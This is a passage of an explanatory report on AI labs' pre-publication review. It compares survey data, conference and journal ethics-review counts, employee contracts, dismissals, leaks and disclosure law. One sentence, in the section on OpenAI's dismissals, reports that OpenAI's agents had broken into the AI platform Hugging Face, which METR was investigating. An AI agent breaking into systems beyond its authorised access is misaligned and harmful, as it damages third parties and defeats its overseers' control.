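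Researchers in companies and universities gave similar answers to some questions. For example, 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers said that AI companies should need explicit permission from creators to train on their text or images. Their experience of pre-publication review must differ far more, because only industry researchers routinely need their employer's permission to publish. An average over both groups would therefore be a poor estimate of how often review affects papers at companies, and in this sample it would mostly describe universities.

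Other large surveys have different aims. O'Donovan and colleagues cite one that asked 2,352 AI scientists about risks and benefits, and a Pew Research Center survey that compared 1,013 experts with the public. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the research group's long-running survey, which asks when AI will reach human-level capabilities and how good or bad the consequences may be. That survey had 2,778 respondents in 2023.

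### What researchers do, as opposed to what they favour

Two studies suggest that researchers' attitudes aren't a good guide to their behaviour. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists at North American universities about the unintended consequences of their research. The interviewees generally thought it important to consider such consequences but rarely did so, partly because academic life rewards fast progress and frequent publication.

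Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap in *Thorny Roses*, a 2022 survey of people who work on language technology. Of the 48 who completed it, 77% called the possible misuse of their work somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. The sample is very small, and 62.5% were academics. Still, many respondents who considered misuse important did not often think about it, so people who favour review may not practise it either.

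Kaffee and colleagues also asked what respondents did to limit misuse. The largest group, 31.8%, did nothing, while 22.7% chose tasks they considered hard to misuse. Like self-censorship, this choice means some papers are never written, but a good survey would need to separate researchers who avoid a subject out of conscience from those who avoid it because of their employer. The survey also found that 61% had used institutional support such as ethics boards, though that figure doesn't show how often a board changed anything.

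Interviews inside companies are more relevant. In *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024), one participant said that earlier layoffs of AI ethics staff had discouraged the participant and colleagues from telling managers about the possible harms of their work. Another participant's team had built an image-recognition algorithm that treated gender as binary. The team didn't want to release it until they could address that, but a product manager wanted it out quickly. Both accounts concern products and conversations with managers, not papers, but a researcher who won't mention a problem to her manager seems unlikely to put it in a paper that the manager has to approve.

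*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of how companies handle AI ethics, including two from 2019 and 49 from 2024. Those studies show that company staff will talk to outside researchers, at least about some subjects. Interviews have also covered expectations about secrecy. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines whether researchers expect labs to release models that automate AI research or keep them internal.

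Surveys have also covered machine learning researchers' experience of peer review. The proportion of respondents who reported that public comments had helped to improve papers fell from about 60% in a 2013 survey to about 30% in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025). A similar question about company lawyers' review, repeated every few years, would show whether that review was changing.

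*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) gives the kind of answer that a survey question about pre-publication review would get. The paper, written by Twitter employees, studies how the company's recommendation algorithm treated political content. Its authors report that four teams had to approve a paper: public policy, investor relations, intellectual property lawyers and communications. Review of their paper began on 27 August 2020, and nobody suggested any changes. They add that Twitter could refuse a paper but, as far as they knew, never had.

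This testimony is useful, especially since the subject was sensitive for Twitter. It gives no end date for the review, so readers can't calculate the turnaround time, and it reports zero refusals without saying how many papers the company reviewed. The account also appeared in a paper that Twitter had to approve, so authors whose paper it had refused could not have described the refusal in the same way.

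### How a survey of life scientists asked about delay

Surveys in the life sciences have asked researchers about their own experience since the 1990s. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* (Kneller, Mongeon and colleagues, 2014) summarises one that Blumenthal and colleagues published in 1997. More than 2,000 academic life scientists took part, and 20% had delayed publication by more than six months. Of those, 28% had done so to "slow dissemination of undesired results", which is 5.6% of everyone surveyed.

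The six-month threshold makes the 20% more informative, because a routine patent check is less likely to explain a delay that long. According to Kneller and colleagues, most American and Canadian research universities now let sponsors delay a paper only for a limited time, usually less than six months, to remove their own confidential information and prepare patent applications.

The 28% is harder to interpret because Blumenthal and colleagues meant it to include both delays that sponsors imposed and self-censorship by scientists. A scientist whose sponsor delayed a paper for a year would have given the same reason as one who chose to hold back an embarrassing result.

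A 2006 survey of American life science faculty compared scientists with and without industry funding. Of those with industry funding, 5% reported a delay of more than six months to hold back unwelcome results, compared with 1% of those without. The difference is consistent with pressure from sponsors, but industry-funded scientists may also do more research with results that somebody would like to hide. The rate for all faculty must lie between 1% and 5%, below the 5.6% in the earlier survey. If the two surveys asked comparable questions, these delays had become less common.

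The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Secrecy and publication* cites a 1994 study in which 58% of 210 life science companies that sponsored research required delays of more than six months. This is compatible with the 20% figure because the 58% is a share of companies, while the 20% is a share of scientists, many of whom had no corporate sponsor. Neither figure measures the share of papers affected. If 100 scientists wrote ten papers each and 20 of them each had one paper delayed, the delays would affect 20% of the scientists but only 2% of the papers.

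The 20% also cannot be applied to AI labs, because the scientists in the 1997 survey worked at universities and could often refuse a sponsor's money, whereas a lab's employees need their own employer's approval. Secrecy also varies between fields. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, a survey of trainees, found that withholding data was more of a problem in the life sciences than in chemical engineering or computer science.

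### A version for AI researchers

An equivalent survey would have to ask about papers as well as people, and could begin with these four questions:

1. In the past three years, how many papers that you co-wrote did you or your co-authors submit to your employer for approval?
2. How many of those did your employer approve unchanged, change, hold for more than 60 days after you were ready to release them, refuse, or leave undecided? A paper can count more than once.
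3. For the latest paper that your employer changed, held or refused, what reason did you get, and what do you think the real reason was?
4. How many other papers did you drop, soften or never start because you expected trouble in review?

The first question provides the denominator. The second uses a threshold of 60 days because six months would be too long for AI. A paper published the day DeepMind's six-month embargo ended would not count as delayed by "more than six months". Sixty days is also the longest delay that the Canadian Association of University Teachers would allow a sponsor, according to Kneller and colleagues. The fourth question separates self-censorship from the employer's decisions, which the 1997 survey didn't do.

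Differences in who replies could easily distort the results. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and has blocked papers by 100 of them. If 30% of those 100 respond because they are angry, and 10% of the other 900 do, then 30 of the 120 responses, or 25%, will report a blocked paper, when the true figure is 10%. But if the 100 fear for their jobs, or have signed contracts that discourage them from answering, perhaps only 5% of them will respond, and the survey will show about 5%. An investigator who didn't know the true figure couldn't tell whether the survey's result was too high or too low.

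Experience suggests that recruiting respondents at commercial labs would be difficult. *Going public* (2023), an interview study about involving the public in AI development, recruited through 47 personal invitations and two posts in online groups for people interested in responsible technology. The sample was small, and many people in it already had an interest in the subject. The researchers also suspected that interviewees had held back details of projects even after being offered anonymity. Blocked papers are a more delicate subject, and at a small lab a paper's topic may be enough to identify its author. Survey techniques that protect respondents could help, but only if respondents trust them.

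A survey of authors can also count the same paper more than once. Carlini's paper on training data had twelve authors, four of whom worked at Google. If all four had responded to this survey, one altered paper would have been counted four times. Papers with many authors would therefore be overrepresented unless only one designated author reported each paper.

Researchers are more likely to remember a refusal than a sentence that a reviewer softened two years earlier, so the survey would probably undercount altered papers more than blocked ones. Authors are also unreliable judges of motive. Satrajit Chatterjee and Google still disagree about why the company refused his team's critique, and his answer to the third question would give his side. Answers to that question would at least show how often authors disbelieve the reason they are given.

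Choosing whom to survey needs as much care as writing the questions. University College London sampled researchers who had written public preprints, which is sensible for a survey of opinions. In a survey about blocked papers, that method would miss anyone whose employer had refused every paper they wrote, and sampling only current employees would miss the DeepMind scientists who quit over the publication rules. A better survey would include current and former research staff and ask each person about the employer they had when they wrote the paper.

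## What rates do review systems that publish their counts report?

Some conferences, universities and scientific journals have published how many items their ethics or security reviewers handled and what those reviewers decided. Unlike AI companies' figures, these include the denominator needed to calculate a rate. The reviewers rarely refused anything, and usually asked for changes more often than they refused. For example, NeurIPS rejected about one in 2,400 submissions on ethical grounds in 2020.

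### Ethics review at NeurIPS

NeurIPS introduced ethics review in 2020. The ordinary reviewers, who judge technical quality, can flag a paper for problems such as data collected without consent. Ethics reviewers then assess the flagged paper and suggest remedies, but the programme committee decides whether to accept it. Chen and Lakkaraju (2024), who chaired that year's ethics review, describe rejection as a rare response to gross violations.

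In the first year, the ethics reviewers saw only the 13 flagged papers that also had strong technical reviews. According to the organisers' account, quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), the conference rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on conditions, such as removing a problematic dataset or discussing the risks more clearly. The other two were presumably accepted without conditions. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) also reports four rejections.

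Synced's *Google, Stanford, & MIT Top NeurIPS 2020 Accepted Papers List* (2020) reports 9,467 full submissions and 1,903 acceptances that year. The four ethics rejections were 0.04% of submissions, but most submissions failed on technical grounds, so the ethics reviewers had no chance to object to them. The four were 0.2% of the roughly 1,907 papers that were otherwise good enough to accept, and 31% of the 13 that got an ethics review.

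In 2021, NeurIPS changed its procedure so that ethics reviewers assessed flagged papers whether or not they were likely to be accepted. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as "educational, not prohibitive". Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. The conference accepted eight papers on ethical conditions, all of which the authors met, and rejected one because its authors couldn't have made the necessary changes before the final deadline. A separate track for datasets, which joined the process late, had ten flagged papers and one rejection partly on ethical grounds.

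Whether a paper got an ethics review depended heavily on who read it. In a 2021 experiment, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, with only three papers in common. A single committee flagged about 2.6% of the papers, while the two together flagged 4.8%. Two labs with identical papers and rules could therefore report very different flag rates only because one had more people read each draft.

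The ethics reviewers often disagreed too. Of the papers that two of them assessed, both found no ethical issue in about 35% and they disagreed on another 26%, calculated from the percentages that Bengio and colleagues give. The organisers also had to search submissions for keywords late in the process, and found papers that nobody had flagged, including some that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons.

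The last usable refusal rate for the main track is from 2021. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that 81 papers in the datasets track were flagged and 31 had confirmed problems. The ethics chairs recommended "rejection or conditional acceptance" for four of those 31, but didn't separate the two. NeurIPS (2023) gives the most recent total, 502 flagged papers out of 13,321 submissions (3.8%), but no outcomes.

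### Ethics review at ACL

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs a leading conference on language technology, published its 2024 outcomes in *2024Q3 Reports* (2024). Reviewers flagged 391 papers, and the ethics chairs decided that 75 needed a full review. About 20 of those dropped out because the authors withdrew them or the conference rejected them for other reasons. One ethics reviewer and one chair assessed each of the rest. They found no issue in one paper, minor issues in 24 and major issues in 27, and recommended rejecting four. ACL doesn't give the total number of submissions, so these figures can't show what share of all papers were flagged or found to have issues.

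ACL authors can get reviews before deciding whether to enter a paper for the conference. They entered 19 of the 24 papers with minor issues, but only seven of the papers with major ones. The papers with major issues may also have had worse technical reviews. But some authors may have decided that the changes were too much work, in which case requesting changes had much the same effect as refusing the paper, at least for that conference. The same thing could happen at a company, where the log would record "changes requested" for a paper that never came out.

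### Stanford's review of research proposals

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review examines AI research before it begins. A panel of faculty from fields such as computer science, philosophy and medicine reads every proposal that the university's AI institute wants to fund. The panel also reads a statement in which the researchers describe the project's risks to society and how they will reduce them. The institute releases no money until the review is over, although it can overrule the panel.

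*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) covers the panel's first year, when it reviewed 41 proposals. The panel asked for a further response on all six large grants and ten of the 35 small ones, or 39% overall. It eventually supported all 41.

One of the large grants was for AI tutors. The panel asked whose data the tutors would learn from, whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers replied that they would design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present and test them on diverse groups of students. The panel accepted this. An AI lab's reviewers might well ask similar questions, but usually about a finished system.

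Zero refusals in 41 proposals is only limited evidence that the panel almost never refuses, because a panel that refused one proposal in 20 on average would still have about a 12% chance of approving all 41. Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that funds the proposals, reports that the panel had reviewed more than 160 by November 2024. HAI says that the panel tells the funder when it thinks a project's risks outweigh its benefits, but not how often this has happened.

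The panel also influenced more projects than those that received formal requests. In a survey of the researchers with small grants, 58% said the review had affected the design of their project, although the panel had asked only 29% of the projects for a further response. Researchers from 12 of the 35 projects didn't reply. Even if the review affected none of those 12, it would have affected about 13 projects, more than the ten that received a formal request. Every team got written comments, and writing the risk statement may have led some of them to change their plans.

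### Security screening at scientific journals

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) publishes 16 journals, including the Journal of Virology, and screens manuscripts for findings that someone could use to cause harm. Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023) describe the process in *Biorisk Management Case Study*. Software searches each manuscript for worrying terms, such as the names of pathogens that the US government regulates, and people check the manuscript against a set of questions. If either check raises a concern, the editor-in-chief reviews the manuscript and may consult a committee of biosecurity experts.

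Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, reports that of 16,000 manuscripts submitted after the society adopted new guidelines in 2003, only three had an additional biosecurity review. That is about 0.02%, less than a hundredth of the rate at which NeurIPS reviewers flagged papers in 2021. Gordon and colleagues write that the journals have never rejected or redacted a manuscript over biosecurity concerns, though they have published some with an accompanying editorial. Nature's publisher identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 as potentially open to misuse and rejected none of them for that reason.

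These rates are so low partly because the editors, following the 2003 guidelines, ask whether the potential harm of publishing outweighs the benefit. That is much harder to establish than the kind of ethical concern that gets a paper flagged at NeurIPS. The editors may also miss things. Nightingale, in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals* (2015), cites a study of 127 editors-in-chief, none of whom had refused a manuscript on security grounds alone. But Harris (2016), a security researcher at the University of Maryland, reports that only 11 of the editors in what appears to be the same survey had any experience of biosecurity review, so the absence of refusals may be weak evidence.

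At a 2008 meeting, an editor at another journal said it had rejected two manuscripts, one on disguising smallpox from the usual tests and one on modelling anthrax attacks. The smallpox paper later appeared in another publication. Harris adds two papers on a new type of botulinum toxin, which the Journal of Infectious Diseases published after the authors agreed to remove the genetic sequence. These four cases have no denominator for calculating a rate, so the comparison below excludes them.

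| System | Items entered | Flagged or closely reviewed | Changes requested | Refused on ethical or security grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 9,467 papers | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 9,122 papers | 265 | 8 as a condition of acceptance | 1 |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 13,321 papers | 502 | Not published | Not published |
| ACL 2024 | Not published | 391 flagged; 56 decided after full review | 51 had issues to address | 4 recommended |
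| Stanford, first year | 41 proposals | 41 | 16 asked to respond | 0 |
| ASM journals, after 2003 | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 | None redacted; other changes unknown | 0 |
| Nature's publisher, 2005–2008 | 74,000 manuscripts | 28 | Not published | 0 |

### Is refusal the rarer outcome?

In every system that reports both outcomes, reviewers asked for changes more often than they rejected papers. The counts were seven to four at NeurIPS in 2020 and 51 to four at ACL. The true margins are probably wider, because the NeurIPS counts include only changes that the conference required for acceptance. In 2021 many ethics reviewers simply suggested that authors discuss a risk or a limitation, and some authors made substantial improvements in response, but nobody counted those improvements.

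Reviewers seem to prefer changes over blocking publication, even for very alarming work. In late 2011, the US government's biosecurity advisory board considered two papers on how a form of H5N1 bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets. It recommended publishing both without certain details. In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing them in full once the organisers had worked out how to explain the work to the public.

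Reviews of scientific quality reject far more papers than ethics reviews do. NeurIPS accepted 20% of its full submissions in 2020, and almost none of the rejections had anything to do with ethics. A company has less reason to be so strict because it doesn't have a limited number of places to fill, but if it also reviews for quality, it could refuse far more papers than the ethics figures suggest. Google gave quality as its reason for refusing both Timnit Gebru's paper and the critique of its chip-design work. If those explanations are true, neither refusal is comparable to the four ethics rejections at NeurIPS.

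Rejecting an application for its quality can also hide what a security review would have decided. The Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, flagged two grant applications for possible misuse between 2009 and early 2014. It funded neither, but told Rappert that it had rejected both on scientific merit. It therefore refused no applications on security grounds, and nobody knows whether it would have funded these two if the science had been better.

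### How these rates would differ at an AI lab

At the rate NeurIPS rejected papers on ethical grounds in 2020, Google, with roughly 800 papers a year, would have refused about one every three years. It is known to have refused two in roughly 16 months, Gebru's and the chip-design critique. Most of the differences between the two kinds of review suggest that a company would refuse more papers than a conference's ethics reviewers do. These two cases fit that expectation, but they are too few to establish a rate.

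The largest difference is that a company has a product to protect, which conference reviewers and Stanford's panel did not, so it has more reasons to change or refuse papers. Harris points out that journal editors have an interest in publishing striking work. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* reports that editors almost always published studies of enhanced viruses in full, usually after asking for more detail about safety. An AI company may also want its name on a famous paper, but it can lose much more than a journal can if the paper helps a competitor.

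Company reviewers also read a larger share of papers. At NeurIPS, ethics reviewers normally saw a paper only if someone had flagged it, and the two-committee experiment showed that flagging could easily depend on chance. If a company's legal and communications teams read every draft, they would find more to object to, which would raise the rate of changes in particular.

NeurIPS published ethics guidelines, and Stanford gave applicants a list of questions with worked examples, so careful authors could fix problems before review. Google's researchers had less guidance in 2020, under a policy that Jeff Dean later called confusing. Unclear rules should raise a lab's rate, at least until authors learn which objections to expect. None of these systems lists studies before their results are known, as a clinical-trial register does, so none can count the work that authors abandoned before review.

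Stanford's panel saw only proposals that had already passed a merit review, and in 2020 the ethics reviewers at NeurIPS saw only papers with strong technical reviews. A lab that reviews every draft will refuse some weak papers for poor science, which raises its overall refusal rate. Including those papers also lowers the share refused for ethical reasons, just as counting every submission at NeurIPS lowers the rate from 0.2% to 0.04%. Informal filtering, as at DeepMind, lowers the overall rate, because a researcher who gives up before a formal decision doesn't count as refused.

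The timing of a review probably affects whether it leads to changes or a refusal. Stanford's researchers could promise a different dataset before they had collected any data. Researchers who have already finished a paper may have to repeat months of experiments. A lab that reviews only finished papers should therefore see fewer major changes and more refusals than Stanford did. The only main-track rejection at NeurIPS in 2021 happened for this reason.

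A refusal by an employer is also more likely to be final. The smallpox paper's author could take it to another publication, but an employee whose company refuses a paper usually can't publish it anywhere. A lab with the same refusal rate as a journal would therefore leave more papers permanently unpublished. Employees also have more reason to accept unwelcome edits than authors who can go elsewhere, which would raise the share of a lab's papers that are changed in review.

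None of these systems publishes a delay rate. In 2024 NeurIPS scheduled the main track's ethics review for ten days in July, and decisions were not due until late September, so the review needn't have delayed anyone. Company review usually comes before submission, so a lab's delay rate will almost certainly be higher than a conference's, but these figures can't show by how much.

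## Why are there so few systematic data?

NeurIPS could report that it rejected four papers on ethical grounds in 2020 because each submission gets one decision. Company decisions are harder to count because it can be unclear which email or meeting contained the decision. At Google, researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about Nicholas Carlini's paper on training data, and Timnit Gebru learned in a meeting that she had to retract hers.

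### Decisions that leave little record

Altered papers are the hardest to count. Suppose a communications manager suggests in a chat message that an author drop a comparison with a rival's product. She agrees, submits the shorter draft for formal review and gets it approved the same week. The log will list the paper as approved unchanged, and nobody could find the alteration unless someone had saved the earlier draft.

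Some refusals are nearly as hard to find, because authors may give up on a paper before anyone formally refuses it. But most companies with an approval process must know which papers they approved and when, or their staff couldn't tell what they could release. Google staff used such records in 2020. Informality is therefore a fair excuse for not counting altered papers, but a poor one for not counting formal refusals or turnaround times.

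Authors can't always supply the missing information either. Google wouldn't tell Gebru who had objected to her paper, and an author in that position can report the outcome but has to guess the motive.

### What employees may say

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that scientists at technology companies generally work under extensive nondisclosure agreements and need approval to publish. These agreements cover confidential information. Some contracts also contain a non-disparagement clause, which bars an employee from criticising the company even if the criticism reveals no secrets.

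In early November 2026 the Washington Post reported that staff at Google DeepMind in London were protesting against such a clause. According to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), the newspaper had read one contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. Spider's Web reports in *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) that the clause had no end date and continued to apply after an employee left. The dispute began after Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind research engineer, criticised Google's military work in a BBC interview. Her former colleagues checked their own contracts, and dozens joined a discussion on an internal platform.

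Google replied that it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and has removed it from new contracts. It also said it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". Existing contracts still contain the clause, and the staff want it deleted, because a promise not to enforce a term is weaker than removing it. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one employee who argued that if the clause can't be enforced, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people". British law protects whistleblowers who reveal something in the public interest, but the researchers still fear that Google will sue them (Jornal 24 Horas, *Funcionários do Google querem ‘revelar a verdade sobre a IA’*, 2026). Many blocked papers would be doubtful cases for that protection anyway, since a six-month embargo on a training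 method, for example, isn't obviously wrongdoing.

The staff were protesting about warnings to the public, but the clause could easily distort evidence about paper review too. Researchers bound by it could say that Google had treated their papers well, but not that Google had buried one to protect Gemini. A survey of people under such a contract would tend to understate how restrictive review is.

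Despite the clause, seven current and former DeepMind scientists described the lab's publication rules to the Financial Times in 2025. But anonymous sources usually have to leave out details that would identify a paper, so readers can't tell whether two sources are describing the same paper.

Even people who leave in protest and write under their own names leave out evidence. Alexander Turner resigned from DeepMind over Google's military contracts and published a long account, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). He writes that he never quotes private words without permission, that readers can't verify his descriptions of private conversations, and that he cut material that would have supported his case. A researcher describing a refused paper would probably face the same problem, because the best evidence would be other people's emails.

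### The dismissals at OpenAI

In *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, Riley (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed dismissing three safety researchers for breaking its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They published a joint letter on 8 October, and OpenAI defended the dismissals again the next day.

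Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports both explanations, along with OpenAI's claim that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials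 before sharing them.

OpenAI disputed this. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*), but did not give specific reasons.

The dismissals suggest that an employee would be taking a risk by telling an outsider that OpenAI had refused a paper, and why, because that would mean passing on internal information. If OpenAI's account is right, the company dismisses people who mishandle such information. If Korbak's is right, even someone whose job is to talk to an outside organisation can be dismissed over how he does it. In either case, a cautious employee would probably decline to answer a survey. But neither account, as reported, concerns a paper in review, so the dismissals aren't evidence that OpenAI punishes people for discussing publication decisions.

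The letter goes further and describes current staff as "afraid to speak". That is plausible, but the letter's authors no longer work there and have an interest in the outcome, and nobody has published a survey of current staff. The episode had a precedent. Riley notes that OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks, and that Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers.

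Taking records out of a company is riskier than talking. In January 2021, Google's systems locked Margaret Mitchell out of the company's network after detecting that an account had sent thousands of files to outside accounts, according to Fortune's *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (2021). Google fired her the next month. An employee who took out a complete review log would run a similar risk.

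### Which cases become public

Outsiders mostly hear from people who have left, complained or leaked. Gebru and Satrajit Chatterjee had lost their jobs, Carlini had complained to colleagues, and somebody leaked the critique of Google's chip-design work. Outsiders rarely hear about researchers who accepted an edit they disliked, and there may be many of them.

Newspapers then choose among the cases they hear about. They are more likely to report that a company softened a paper about its own product's failings than that lawyers deleted a paragraph about how a team filtered its training data, even if other researchers needed that paragraph to reproduce the result.

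Suppose a lab blocks 100 papers, 20 because they are embarrassing and 80 to protect trade secrets. If newspapers report on one in four of the embarrassing papers but only one in 40 of the others, the public will hear of five embarrassing papers and two trade-secret ones. Readers would conclude that the lab blocks papers mostly to protect its image, although it blocked only a fifth of them for that reason. Papers blocked over fears of misuse would be even less likely to come to light, because the researchers who wrote them often agree with the decision.

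Selection also affects comparisons between companies. Most of the named papers in the public record came from Google, which is weak evidence that its review is unusually strict. Google publishes hundreds of AI papers a year and hired many of its researchers when they could expect to publish freely. A company that had never let its staff publish much would have fewer disappointed authors and probably fewer leaks.

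### Do leaks imply many more hidden cases?

Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the known leaks from technology companies "likely indicative of a much larger volume of suppressed research". Much of their evidence comes from Meta. Four of its staff gave Congress documents that they said showed the company hiding research on risks to children who used its virtual reality products. They alleged that Meta had deleted and edited evidence of harm. Meta replied that any such deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Frances Haugen had earlier leaked Meta's internal research on Instagram and teenagers' mental health. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also cite Gebru's case, but they wrongly describe her paper as already published when Google told her to retract it.

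The number of leaks depends on how many cases exist and how likely each one is to leak. We would expect three leaks from six cases if half of them leak, or from 300 if one in 100 does. To infer a large hidden total, we need independent grounds for thinking that leaks are rare, and strict contracts and dismissals provide some grounds. But the most alarming findings are presumably the most likely to leak, so the hidden cases may be numerous and mostly minor. Leaks are also hard to count because one employee with a cache of documents can reveal dozens of studies at once.

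Much of the Meta material is a poor guide to paper review because it came from internal research, some of which nobody may have intended to publish. Keeping a user study private can be a serious matter, but it isn't the same as blocking a paper that its authors wanted to publish.

Even without the leaks, there is strong evidence that review alters more AI papers than outsiders know about, because Jeff Dean said that papers often need changes in review and outsiders can name only a handful. The evidence for unknown blocked papers is much weaker. The Twitter employees who described their company's review knew of no refusals, so a company with no leaked cases may sometimes have blocked no papers.

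Facebook staff published a paper reporting that one intervention had substantially reduced hate speech, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper by the company on an intervention that failed. Some interventions very likely did fail. However, scientists everywhere tend not to write up failures, so such papers could be missing even if reviewers never blocked one.

### Papers that nobody submitted

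Even a complete log of review decisions would miss studies that researchers never began, whether they censored themselves or followed a lawyer's advice. The Meta staff who went to Congress said that company lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children using virtual reality headsets, in order to avoid regulatory concerns. A team that followed this advice would have no results to write up, so reviewers would have no draft to block. Google's 2020 rule on consulting other teams before starting sensitive work could have had a similar effect.

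Researchers can also influence a result long before review, through the design of a study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare two standards of statistical evidence in research involving Meta. In a study of benefits to well-being, Meta accepted results with a *p*-value below 0.1, a more lenient threshold than the usual 0.05. (A low *p*-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a result at least that strong.) In later work on the 2020 US election, researchers found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The *p*-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after a correction for testing many outcomes at once. The researchers treated the effect as not significant, though it would have met the more lenient threshold. There are good reasons to make that correction, and the comparison doesn't show that anyone was afraid of a reviewer. But a cautious threshold chosen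 out of such fear would have looked like ordinary method.

Asking researchers directly would help only partly. People often drop ideas because they are dull, difficult or already taken, and expecting an argument with the legal team may be one reason among several.

### What the law requires companies to disclose

California's main law on advanced AI and the European Union's AI Act mainly concern AI models, and neither requires a company to report how many papers it blocked, delayed or altered.

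California enacted *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) in September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, summaries of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

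Some findings from a blocked paper could still come out this way. If the paper described a catastrophic risk that the company had assessed under its framework, the company would have to publish a summary of that assessment when it released the model. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that blocked a paper about a serious danger could break the law by then denying that the danger existed. A paper on bias, copyright or a weakness in a chatbot would usually fall outside these rules.

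The act's rule on redactions comes closest to requiring companies to report what review changed. A company may remove passages from documents the act requires to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. If that rule had covered research papers in 2020, readers of Carlini's paper would have known that Google had removed a discussion of legal risks.

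The act's whistleblower provisions are also narrow. They protect employees who contact the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The provisions do not protect a researcher who tells a newspaper or a survey team about an ordinary refusal to allow publication.

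The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the models that pose the greatest risks must also test those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A regulator could receive all this information without learning that a company had blocked publication of a paper about its model.

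### The case for not publishing a count

Employees don't supply the figures because of contracts and fear, but the companies could release the totals at any time. No lab is known to have explained publicly why it doesn't, though labs could make three respectable arguments for withholding them.

One reason is that small numbers could identify people. If a lab with 60 papers a year reported a single refusal, most of its staff could probably name the authors. A yearly total largely solves this problem at a company the size of Google. A smaller lab could combine three years of figures or report "fewer than five". NeurIPS announced its four ethics rejections without naming the papers, and an outsider would have had little chance of guessing which of the more than 9,000 submissions they were.

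A lab could also argue that its reasons are secret. "Refused because it describes a way around DNA screening" would point readers to the hazard, and "held until the product launches in March" would give away the launch. Publishing only totals would avoid both problems. Knowing that a company refused 12 papers last year, four of them over possible misuse, would barely help a criminal or a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI revealed far more than that in their joint statement on cryptography. Monthly figures would be riskier because a sudden jump could hint at a discovery, so a lab would do better to publish once a year.

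California has adopted a similar compromise for other sensitive information. Every year from 2027, the state must publish anonymised reports on safety incidents and summaries of what whistleblowers have told it, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*.

The third argument is that people would misread a refusal rate. If labs published only totals, a lab that rejects many papers for weak experiments would look more secretive than one whose researchers have given up submitting anything controversial. Breaking the total down by reason would help, but the smaller numbers would again risk identifying authors. A lab with three refusals in a year might have to report one for quality, one for a trade secret and one for possible misuse. A large company could publish the breakdown every year without much difficulty, but a small one might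 have to combine several years of decisions first.

The first company to publish its refusal rate would have the only public figure in the industry. Journalists would have nothing to compare it with, and rivals that refused more papers could stay silent. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others, even if its own rate would look reasonable beside theirs.

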